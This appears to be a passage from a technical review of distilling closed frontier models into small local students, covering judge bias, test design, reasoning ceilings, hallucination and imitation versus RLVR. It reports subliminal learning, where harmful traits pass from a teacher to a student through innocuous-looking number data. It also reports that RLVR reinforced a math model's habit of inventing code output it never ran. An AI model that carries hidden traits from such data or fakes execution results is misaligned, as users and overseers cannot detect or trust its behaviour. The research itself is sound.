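The untrained 14B student was only 1.7 points behind its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on the chat prompts and slightly ahead on the separate set, so these results can't show that training closed a gap in ability. The adversarially trained student also wrote answers a third longer than the teacher's on the chat prompts, which may have raised its score. But length can't fully explain the scores, since GPT-5-Chat did well with short answers. Human raters compared the trained student with its untrained and SFT versions, but not with GPT-5-Chat.

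In Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the same method raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 only from 24.2% to 27.5%, or about 16 more correct answers in 480 attempts. Its teacher scored 80.8%. When the student could write a reasoning trace first, the method raised its score only from 70.4% to 70.7%. The mathematics student closed 6% of the gap to its teacher without a reasoning trace, compared with 124% for the chat student.

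The contrast between the two experiments shows that success in judged chat doesn't indicate how much the same method will achieve on problems with definite answers. Because the experiments used different students, teachers and training prompts, the contrast doesn't show that the 14B student is bad at mathematics, that its improvement in chat was only style, or that the method can't teach mathematics to a larger student. To find out whether one student improved at both chat and problems with definite answers, a developer would have to test it on both before and after training.

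### Judges that favor their own students

Automatic judges have another bias that matters for distillation. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 30,000 prompts from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each teacher's answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another.

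Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in 40% when Gemini is. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this excess averaged 24% when the students were Mistral models and 28% when they were Qwen models. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias depends on the pair of models.

In further tests, the judge's bias was largest in favor of the smallest students. The researchers suspect that small models mostly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting, which the judge then prefers. The bias also appeared when the judge and teacher were different models from the same family. This was the case in the chat tests above, where OpenAI made both the GPT-4o judge and the GPT-5-Chat teacher.

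### A test plan

A developer should run every test on the untrained student, the trained student and the teacher, and decide in advance what result would count as success. One workable order is:

| Test | Result that would count as real transfer |
|---|---|
| 1. New tasks with checkable answers | The student beats its untrained version when both have good prompts and the same token limit |
| 2. Tasks outside the training mix | It also improves where the same skill appears in another subject or format |
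| 3. Factual questions | It gives more correct answers without giving more wrong ones |
| 4. Pass@1 and pass@k | Both rise; a rise in pass@1 alone means more reliable use of existing ability |
| 5. Judged answers | It keeps its lead with an unrelated judge and after corrections for length and style |
| 6. Old abilities | The gains remain and no important score falls below a limit set beforehand |
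| 7. Search for test questions in the training data | The gains remain on newly written problems and after removing any matches |

For tasks with checkable answers, a fair comparison lets the untrained student reason before answering if the trained one does. Letting the untrained Qwen3-4B write a reasoning trace nearly tripled its AIME 2024 score. A developer who compared a trained student that reasons at length with an untrained one that answers directly would credit the teacher with ability the student already had. Counting malformed answers separately also helps, because fixing the format can raise accuracy without improving the student's decisions.

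Small gains may be chance. Suppose that on 400 tasks the trained student solves 70 that the untrained one failed and fails 30 that it solved. The net gain is 40 tasks, or 10 points. If $b$ is the number of tasks gained, $c$ the number lost and $n$ the total, the standard error of the gain is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n},$$

which is 2.5 points here. A gain four times its standard error is very unlikely to be luck. The formula assumes independent tasks, so a thousand decisions about one home-care shift would provide much less evidence than a thousand decisions about different shifts.

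A student can improve more on tasks that seem unlike its training data than on tasks that seem similar. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 attempts by GLM-4.7, mostly at fixing software and using a command line, and held back five other tests until the end. The student's success rate rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on medical-record tasks and from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial ones, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a code-editing test that looks closer to its training. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to operate the agent software, which would help with almost any task. A developer can check this by counting how many of the untrained student's attempts fail because of invalid commands.

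Factual questions should require a written answer, and the student should be allowed to say that it doesn't know. Otherwise a student that has learned to guess confidently can look better informed. When the task is to summarize a document or answer from it, the test should check whether the document supports each statement. Chaganti's 0.6B student of a reasoning teacher scored 18.7 points above the untrained model on an overall checklist for summaries. On faithfulness to the article, it scored 73.1, compared with 77.8 for the student of a teacher without reasoning training. That difference could be chance, but the better-written summaries were not more faithful.

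To compare pass@k, the trained and untrained students should make the same number of attempts at the same temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Problems that the untrained student never solved are the most informative. Repeated successes on many of these problems after training are much stronger evidence of new ability than a single success, which may be luck.

If the task needs a model as judge, the judge should come from a different family from both the teacher and the student, and should compare each pair of answers in both orders. To correct for length, the developer can estimate how the chance of winning depends on the difference in length, then compare the models at a difference of zero. To correct for style, the developer can have a model rewrite both models' answers in a plainer style, then judge them again. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) provides a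 prompt for this, which tells the model to make an answer concise and remove flourishes without changing the meaning or fixing factual errors. It is also useful to plant errors in some good answers, because a judge that gives those answers the same scores as before isn't measuring accuracy.

Abilities the student had before training need separate scores, because an average can hide a large loss. Li's dialogue-game student lost 16.6 points on following precise instructions while its general average barely changed. Wenshuo Wang's *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists other properties that a task score can miss, including whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it refuses the right requests, and whether it handles unusual input. He cites tests of small code models on programs that had been rewritten but still did the same thing. Under adversarial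 changes, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did, although their ordinary accuracy had seemed well preserved.

The search for test questions in the training data should cover the teacher's answers as well as the prompts, because a teacher that has seen a public test may reproduce its questions when asked to invent new ones. Gudibande and colleagues dropped any evaluation prompt whose wording overlapped with a training example by more than 20% on a standard measure. This filter catches near-copies but can miss a problem that has new names and the same solution, so the final test should include problems written after data collection ended. If the student does much worse on those than on older problems of similar difficulty, it has probably memorized some of the answers to the older ones.

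### Reading the results for an invented student

The figures below are invented. An 8B student has trained on a closed teacher's chat answers and math solutions. A judge assigns the chat score, and the other three tests have 400 questions each.

| Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged chat | 46 | 51 | 52 | 83% |
| New mathematics problems | 40% | 58% | 85% | 40% |
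| Scheduling puzzles, not in training | 30% | 33% | 80% | 6% |
| Factual questions | 35% | 33% | 75% | −5% |

The 83% for chat is the least convincing result, because the gap was only six points and the judge may score the student's new style higher. The mathematics result is better evidence of ability, even though the share of the gap closed is half as large, because the student solves 72 more problems, far more than chance would explain. If its pass@64 also rises, the student can solve problems it couldn't solve before. If pass@64 stays the same, it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

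The student solved 12 more scheduling puzzles after training than before. If it solved 42 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 30 it had previously solved, the standard error of the gain is about 8.5 puzzles, so the gain could easily be luck. The improvement in mathematics has not clearly carried over to another kind of reasoning.

The drop on factual questions is also small enough to be chance, but the share of wrong answers may have changed more. Suppose the student used to answer 35% of the questions correctly and 45% wrongly, and said it didn't know the other 20%. If it now answers 33% correctly and 65% wrongly, and says it doesn't know only 2% of the time, it has learned to sound as confident as the teacher without gaining the teacher's knowledge.

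## Abilities that stay behind after training

Even a student that gains real ability rarely learns to do everything its teacher can. Some gaps come from the student's size, and others from what the training text covers.

### Problems the student could not already solve

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much small students gained from on-policy distillation. In September, Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3 students with 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B parameters, using 13,597 competition mathematics problems. In some runs, teacher and student both answered directly. In others, both wrote a long reasoning trace before answering, and the students began with SFT on short worked solutions to learn the format.

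The table gives average scores, in percent, on two math competitions (AIME 2026 and AMC 2023) and 200 GSM8K problems. Under "Many attempts", a problem counts as solved if at least one of 48 attempts succeeds, or one of 32 for GSM8K.

| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answers | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 79.1 |
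| 1.7B, direct answers | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.6B, direct answers | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.3 |
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.5 |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 62.8 |
| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 |

In one attempt, the teacher scored 59.5% with direct answers and 85.7% with long reasoning. The trained 4B, 1.7B and 0.6B students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of the teacher's direct-answer score, and 76%, 46% and 34% of its long-reasoning score. These percentages include what the students could already do before training. With long reasoning, training closed 37% of the gap to the teacher for the 4B student, 7% for the 1.7B student and 9% for the 0.6B student.

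The experimenters describe two upper limits on a trained student's score in one attempt, which are the teacher's score and the best the student could do before distillation. Smaller students stayed further below the teacher's score. The trained students stayed below the second limit in all 27 comparisons, which covered three sizes, three tests and three training setups. One of the setups was long reasoning after SFT on the teacher's own solutions.

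The problems a student could solve before distillation set only a loose ceiling on its later performance, because a problem solved once in 48 attempts counts as fully within reach. The source of the gains is stronger evidence. Depending on the student, 23% to 60% of the test problems were ones it had never solved before distillation, but at most an eighth of its improvement came from these. Nearly all the rest came from problems it had already solved sometimes.

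In a few cases, training increased a student's reach, meaning the share of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts. The long-reasoning 4B student solved 70% of the AIME 2026 problems at least once in 48 attempts, up from 40% before training, or about nine more problems out of 30. The reach of the 0.6B student that answered directly rose from 74.5% to 94.5% on GSM8K, but mainly because it learned to write down its final answer. The two smaller long-reasoning students lost some reach.

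On-policy distillation can only reinforce text that the student writes, so it makes sense that it mostly helps the student reach solutions it already finds occasionally. The teacher in this experiment was another small open-weight model, which supplied its token probabilities. SFT on a frontier model's solutions trains the student on text it would never have written, but the experiment did not test how much this helps it solve problems it could not solve before.

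### Knowing when to stop

A student that reasons at length must also be able to end its reasoning. A Qwen3 model does this by writing a special marker, and then gives its answer. In the runs that began with short solutions, the students largely stopped writing this marker at the sixth training step, when their typical attempt reached the limit of 7,168 tokens.

| Student | Attempts that ended their reasoning, steps 1–5 | Steps 6–10 | Early endings with a correct answer | Teacher's median probability of ending there |
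|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 61.7% | 21.1% | 52.1% | 0.976 |
| 1.7B | 44.5% | 12.8% | 12.8% | 0.764 |
| 0.6B | 58.3% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 0.673 |

The 4B student still finished some attempts later in training, but the two smaller students finished almost none. Students that answered directly did not have this problem.

Training could only select among the places where a student already stopped. An attempt that ran on contained no end marker to reward. The teacher's probabilities would not have favored one anyway, because in a typical unfinished attempt its probability of ending the reasoning never exceeded about one in ten million. The teacher normally stops at the end of a sound derivation, which the student had not reached.

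Training mostly reduced how often the model stopped with a wrong answer. In a check on the official chat-trained version of Qwen3-0.6B, the model stopped with a correct answer in 30.5% of attempts before distillation and 31.1% after 20 steps, although it finished far fewer attempts overall. If its attempts had simply grown too long for the limit, that figure would have dropped to 22.9%.

However, the teacher did not directly penalize most of the wrong stops. It gave the end marker a median probability of 0.673 where the 0.6B student stopped, and nearly all of those stops came with wrong answers. Given identical text, the chat-trained model also ranked the marker first in the same places before and after training. Training probably changed the text leading up to those places, so the student reached them less often. A 4B student still had many good stops after training, while a 0.6B student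 had very few even before it.

For the 0.6B student, training mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer. Attempts that gave only wrong answers fell from 43% to 13%, while attempts with no answer rose from 33% to 58%. Many unfinished attempts contained the correct number, usually in the first quarter of the text. On problems with answers of at least three digits, the correct number appeared in 21% to 30% of unfinished attempts, while the answer to a different problem appeared in 4% to 5%. Some of these attempts were close to a solution, although the presence of the correct number doesn't show this by itself. When the end marker was added to the chat-trained model's unfinished attempts, it answered correctly in 36% of those on problems it had usually solved before training and 5% of those on problems it had never solved.

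A developer with a closed teacher can't assume that complete examples will prevent this. In the third setup, the students first trained on 1,524 of the teacher's finished solutions, which averaged 4,809 tokens. Their outputs reached the token limit from the first step of distillation. In the final test, the 1.7B and 0.6B students never finished an attempt and wrote an average of 186 and 150 "final" answers per attempt, respectively. The scoring counted an attempt as correct if any of those answers was right, which inflated their scores. Shorter teacher solutions are safer for students this small, and the developer should count unfinished attempts separately from wrong ones.

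### Factual knowledge

A student can sometimes work out a mathematical result it has never seen, but it has to store a fact like a minor composer's birthplace in its parameters or find it in a document. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and estimated that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter if it sees each fact often enough. By that estimate, a 4B model could hold at most about one gigabyte of facts, and a 400B model a hundred times as much. A student fine-tuned on a teacher's answers sees most facts only a few times, so in practice fine-tuning adds much less.

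Training on a stronger model's answers can also teach the student to guess. Suppose the teacher answers thousands of questions about obscure people and almost never says "I don't know", because it knows the answers. SFT makes the student more likely to produce those answers, but when it can't recall the right name or date, the easiest pattern to learn is to give one confidently anyway. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that a model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than ones it already knew, and that as it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had known before.

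Results from distilled students fit this explanation. Gudibande and colleagues' 13B student and Guha and colleagues' 7B student both did worse on knowledge questions after training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that distillation alone tended to increase hallucination (confident false statements), while SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally reduced it.

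Newer small models have the same weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared two of them with GPT-5 in April. The overall index combines many tests. The factual score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by answering wrongly.

| Model | Overall index | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
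| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | −45 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 | −30 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 42 | −10 |

The 27B model matched GPT-5 overall but did far worse on facts. A much larger model in the same family did better on facts, as expected if size limits how much a model can store, but it still trailed GPT-5 by 20 points. Part of that difference may come from how readily each model declines to answer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the models differ in all of their training.

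A developer can avoid much of the problem by putting the necessary facts in the prompt. The home-care student, for example, gets the caregiver's record in its prompt, so it doesn't need to have memorized it. For questions without a document, the developer can test the untrained student several times on each one. If it never answers correctly, the developer can replace the teacher's answer with "I don't know" in the training data.

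### Tasks outside the training data

A student can nearly match its teacher on the tests closest to its training and still get worse on others. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly with Qwen3-8B as the student. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B was the teacher, and each student trained on GSM8K, MATH or DAPO, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the students averaged 99.3% of the teacher's score. On AMC 2023 and two years of AIME, they averaged 3.0 points below the student's score before distillation, even though the teacher was generally stronger on those tests.

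The loss was larger when the teachers were versions of Qwen3-8B itself, given more reinforcement learning on one of the three sets. Those students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on the familiar tests but lost 8.6 points on the harder ones. Much of that decline may have come from their teachers, which had lost 11.4 points.

The way Wang and colleagues grouped the tests inflates this larger loss. They called a test familiar if all three specialist teachers kept at least 97% of the original model's score on it, so any test on which one of them got clearly worse went into the unfamiliar group. The result with the 32B teacher is better evidence because the grouping did not depend on that teacher's scores. But its three-point loss is small, and the researchers did not check whether it would recur in independent training runs.

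They also ran a cleaner test with a 100M-parameter model. They pretrained it on arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, used reinforcement learning on problems that needed 11 to 14 to turn it into a teacher, and distilled that teacher into a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The student closed 93% to 96% of its gap with the teacher on problems of 11 to 14 operations, but only 76% to 86% on problems of 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on.

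Students also had trouble combining skills. One Qwen3-8B student learned programming from one teacher and reading long documents from another. It improved at both, but on questions about long pieces of code it scored 44%, the same as before training, while its teachers scored 50% and 58%. A student that learned programming and tool use made a small gain on SWE-bench Verified, which requires both. Its success rate rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, compared with 9.8% for its teacher.

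Broader training data helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the GSM8K problems with more varied ones, the student of the 32B teacher outscored its untrained version on all five mathematics tests. For AIME, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded, whereas the earlier losses were in average accuracy, so the improvement may not be directly comparable with those losses.

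Another remedy that works with a closed teacher is to train the student, on some of the prompts, to match a frozen copy of itself from before training. This discourages changes in areas the teacher's data doesn't cover. A student trained on GSM8K by one of the specialist teachers scored 60.8% on AIME 2025, below its original 65.8%. Adding programming prompts graded by the frozen copy raised its AIME score to 67.5% and lowered its GSM8K score by only 0.2 points. The method improved scores on five of eight unfamiliar tests.

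### What a teacher can put into written advice

Some of a teacher's advantage consists of procedures it can describe, such as always checking a particular thing first. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, tested how much of the gap such descriptions can close without any training. Claude Opus 4.5 solved practice problems and wrote short pieces of general advice, each with a note on when to use it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller closed model, read the notes, picked the advice that seemed relevant and then answered a new problem with that advice in its prompt. Neither model used a long reasoning trace. The scores are in percent:

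| Task | Haiku alone | Haiku with advice | Opus alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the pieces of a cut shape | 58.7 | 70.7 | 82.0 | 52% |
| Matching columns between two tables | 49.8 | 67.5 | 79.7 | 59% |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6 | 66.6 | 91.6 | None |
| Competition mathematics | 55.9 | 55.2 | 94.5 | None |

The advice helped when it applied to many problems and gave a step that Haiku usually left out. For the shapes, the advice was to trace the boundary of each piece, and the share of answers that did this doubled from 23% to 46%. For the tables, Haiku matched an average of 2.2 columns per problem without advice and 3.2 with it, which equals the average number in the correct answers.

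In the word puzzles, the most popular advice was to look for a hidden word that goes with every word in a group. Haiku already did this in 87% of its answers, and the advice didn't help it find the word. The mathematics advice contained new techniques, but each suited only a few problems, and Haiku selected none of them in 75% of attempts.

Haiku is a closed model and was not trained in the experiment, so the results give little evidence of what SFT could achieve. Thousands of worked puzzles might teach a student to notice connections that no written rule describes. Opus also improved when it read its own advice, from 82% to 90% on the shapes, so some of Haiku's gain may come from a reminder that would help any model rather than from knowledge that only the teacher had.

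Ozdayi and Wadhwa also gave the advice to an untrained open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its average over the 119 test problems rose from 73% to 80%, mostly because its score on the tables rose from 40.8% to 67.1%. A developer can run the same trial on a local student before paying for training data. If a page of advice closes most of the gap, training may be unnecessary, though the longer prompts take more time and memory. With the advice, Haiku's cost per table problem more than tripled.

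A model may be unable to correct its errors even when it is told exactly what they are. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write text that met strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program reported every remaining error, and the model could revise up to eight times. Twelve local models with 1.7B to 32B parameters met all the requirements 39.3% of the time on average, compared with 83.3% for seven models accessed through an online service.

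Size doesn't explain the whole difference. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, more often than Qwen3-32B (56.0%) and slightly more often than the 70B version of Llama (72.6%). When Llama 8B and Qwen3-14B revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%. Jiang and colleagues did not test distillation, but their results support comparing several student models before choosing one for work that involves correcting mistakes.

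### What transfers without being asked for

However, students readily pick up unintended habits from their teachers. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students of 0.5B to 1B parameters on mathematics solutions from three families of teachers. Each family consisted of six blends, in different proportions, of a reasoning model and a model that gives short answers. When a teacher wrote long solutions full of words such as "wait" and "recheck", so did its students.

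In 41 of the 54 combinations of student and teacher, the trained student scored below its untrained version on MATH problems. Kim and colleagues linked the long, hesitant style to 5 to 8 of the 16 directions of change in the parameter update. Removing those directions cut the hesitation words by at least 90%, but no edit brought the students' average accuracy above that of the untrained models. These students were tiny, and the short-answer teacher could also solve every training problem, so the students had little to learn from the long solutions except style.

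Errors and refusals also transfer, but a developer can find them by searching the teacher's answers. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also pick up traits from data that shows no visible sign of them, which they called *subliminal learning*. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence that broke the required format. They then trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

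The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and a little further training changes the teacher's by $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the training prompts change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap of this change with the teacher's is

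$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and normally moves toward it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Hidden transfer of this kind is unlikely for most developers because a closed teacher and an open-weight student rarely start from the same base model. The risk is greater when the teacher was trained from the student's base model, and the developer should then test the teacher's behavior as well as filter its answers.

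### How far local models trail the frontier

The gap a developer faces depends on how good local models are before any training. The best open-weight models are now fairly close to the closed frontier. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. On its capability index, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, caution that the true gap is probably larger because companies don't always release their strongest models.

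Other tests found a somewhat longer lag. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. Britain's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, released in June. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

These models are far too large for ordinary local hardware. GLM-5.2 has 753B parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). For models that fit on one gaming GPU, the latest estimate of the lag is 6 to 12 months, from Epoch AI in August 2025. Epoch AI added that the lag might be longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

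More recent scores suggest the lag has stayed in roughly that range. The 27B model in the April comparison matched GPT-5 at its medium setting about eight months after GPT-5's release. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best model that could run on a laptop with 128 GB of memory scored 47 on the same company's index in May, up from 10 two years earlier. The best closed models had scored 57 in April. In August, Willison reported that Qwen3.8 27B had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna.

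Matching those scores on a local machine can be slow. On a newer and harder version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* scores that model at 20 points with its highest reasoning setting and 10 without reasoning. At the highest setting, the model averaged 29 minutes per task on a hosted service, and most laptops would take longer. Student models with 4B or 8B parameters are faster but start further behind than any of these estimates suggest.

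## Imitation compared with self-improvement

A developer who can check answers automatically can train the student on its own checked attempts instead of buying answers from a teacher. Researchers disagree about which works better. Some hold that a small model can't discover by itself what a strong teacher can show it, because training on its own attempts only reinforces answers it already finds occasionally. Others hold that this training teaches the student skills it can use on new problems, while imitation teaches it only the teacher's way of solving the training problems.

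### Training on the student's own attempts

The simplest kind of self-improvement keeps the student's correct attempts and trains on them. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a version called STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes its working and an answer for every training problem.
2. A program compares the answers with the known ones and discards the wrong attempts.
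3. For each problem it missed, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write working that leads there.
4. The original model goes through SFT on all the working that ended correctly, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Without the hints, a problem the model never solves adds nothing to its training. The hints let the model learn from problems it failed, but reasoning written to reach a known answer can be unsound even when the final answer is correct.

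RLVR also learns from wrong attempts, and it collects new attempts after each update. If $M$ of $K$ attempts at a problem pass the check, with at least one pass and one failure, the common version (called GRPO) gives each pass and each failure these weights:

$$w_+=\sqrt{\frac{K-M}{M}},\qquad w_-=-\sqrt{\frac{M}{K-M}}.$$

If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. Woodward and colleagues show that for a small update, training with these weights amounts to SFT on the student's own attempts, with each attempt's loss multiplied by its weight. A negative weight makes an attempt less likely. To keep updates small, the algorithm stops rewarding a change once the probability has moved by about 20% since the student wrote the text.

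A group in which every attempt fails still has no effect on the update. Larger groups make this less likely, but on a problem that the student solves once in 200 tries, a group of 32 attempts still contains no success 85% of the time.

Kim and colleagues compared filtered self-training with RLVR in May 2025. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each of 7,500 MATH problems, kept up to eight correct ones per problem, and ran one round of SFT on them without hints. The scores are in percent:

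| Starting model | Training | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| Untrained | SFT on its own correct answers | 74.7 | 63.4 |
| Untrained | RLVR | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| Untrained | SFT on the RLVR model's correct answers | 80.5 | 74.2 |
| RLVR model | SFT on its own correct answers | 84.4 | 74.4 |

Self-training helped mainly on the problems the model had practiced, while the gain from RLVR carried over to new ones. Training the original model on the RLVR model's correct answers worked almost as well as RLVR itself, so those answers must have contained something the original model's own correct answers lacked. It is unclear what made them better, since they were not noticeably longer and used fewer words such as "wait". The experiment is weak evidence against STaR as a whole, because the experiment included neither hints nor repeated rounds.

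### Evidence that imitation reaches further

The best-known evidence for imitation comes from DeepSeek, which published a comparison with its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek gave one 32B Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained another by SFT on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, which has 671B parameters. These are the scores for a single attempt, in percent:

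| Test | Reinforcement learning | SFT on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| Recent programming problems | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 had learned to reason largely through its own reinforcement learning. A small student can therefore gain more from a large model's reinforcement learning than from its own, but some model has to be trained that way first.

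In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR changes which problems a model can solve or only how often it solves them. With one attempt per problem, RLVR models beat their starting models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version in 128 attempts. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. RLVR makes a model's output less varied, but raising the temperature to restore the variety did not close the gap.

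Distillation behaved differently. A 7B student of R1 solved more problems than its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts.

Kim and colleagues tested what in a teacher's answers extends a student's reach, meaning the set of problems it can solve given many attempts. Within 256 attempts per problem, a 1.5B student that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (70.0%), while its starting model solved 17 (56.7%). The starting model solved no more of them with 512 attempts. Kim and colleagues then trained their own 1.5B student on QwQ-32B's solutions, using only problems that the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its reach did not grow. They conclude that distillation extends reach only when it brings new knowledge.

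That is plausible, but new knowledge was not the only difference between the two students. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 examples from a much stronger teacher, while the other trained on at most 30,000. A cleaner test would use one teacher and two training sets of equal size, one of them limited to problems the student could already solve.

Some of the losses Kim and colleagues report may also be due to chance. The starting model solved 18 of the MATH-500 problems only one to four times each in 256 attempts, and the RLVR model never solved three of those 18. If the 18 were spread evenly over that range, an unchanged model would miss two or three of them in 256 new attempts. The student of QwQ-32B missed seven, which is harder to attribute to chance.

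### Evidence that practice works better

More recent comparisons have favored practice. In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the same training questions. The teacher was a 14B Qwen2.5 model that had been through RLVR, except that the smallest student learned from a 1.5B one. It wrote one answer per question. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests, in percent:

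| Student | Before | Distillation | RLVR | Distillation, then RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Gemma2-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

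RLVR beat distillation for seven of the eight students. All five students trained with both methods did best with distillation followed by RLVR. This combination scored 6 to 7 points higher than RLVR alone for Gemma and the smaller Llama model, but at most 1.3 points higher for the Qwen models. The half-point lead for Qwen2.5-1.5B means little because the paper gives two different averages for its RLVR version, 64.6% and 62.0%.

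Distillation still raised the share of problems the students could solve within 128 attempts by more than RLVR did, as in the 2025 experiments.

The exception in the table is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes Python code in its solutions and then generates the program's output without running it. RLVR reinforced this behavior because enough of these solutions reached the correct answer, while distillation removed it because the teacher's answers contained no code. Yue and colleagues used the same starting model when they compared distillation with RLVR, so this behavior may have contributed to their result.

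Woodward and colleagues also compared the two methods on one set of problems, in quantum field theory. Their student was the 7B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. It trained either on correct solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B or on its own attempts, using easy problems that a language model had generated. The scores are average success rates in percent:

| Test problems | Before | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
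| Generated, easy | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Generated, medium | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| From textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| From research papers | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench, a theoretical physics test | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did better than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on problems like those in training, but worse on problems written by people. RLVR also did better when models had five attempts at each problem. On problems from research papers, the share solved at least once rose from 33.0% to 39.8% after RLVR but was 32.2% after SFT.

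After training, the RLVR student corrected itself more often in successful attempts, 20.6 times on average instead of 12.9. The SFT student wrote longer answers but corrected itself less.

This supports the claim that copying generalizes poorly, with two reservations. Students trained on solutions to the medium problems, or to problems of all difficulties, did better on the human-written tests than the SFT student in the table. The student had also already learned from R1, so the RLVR column measures practice after an earlier round of imitation.

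### Why the results differ

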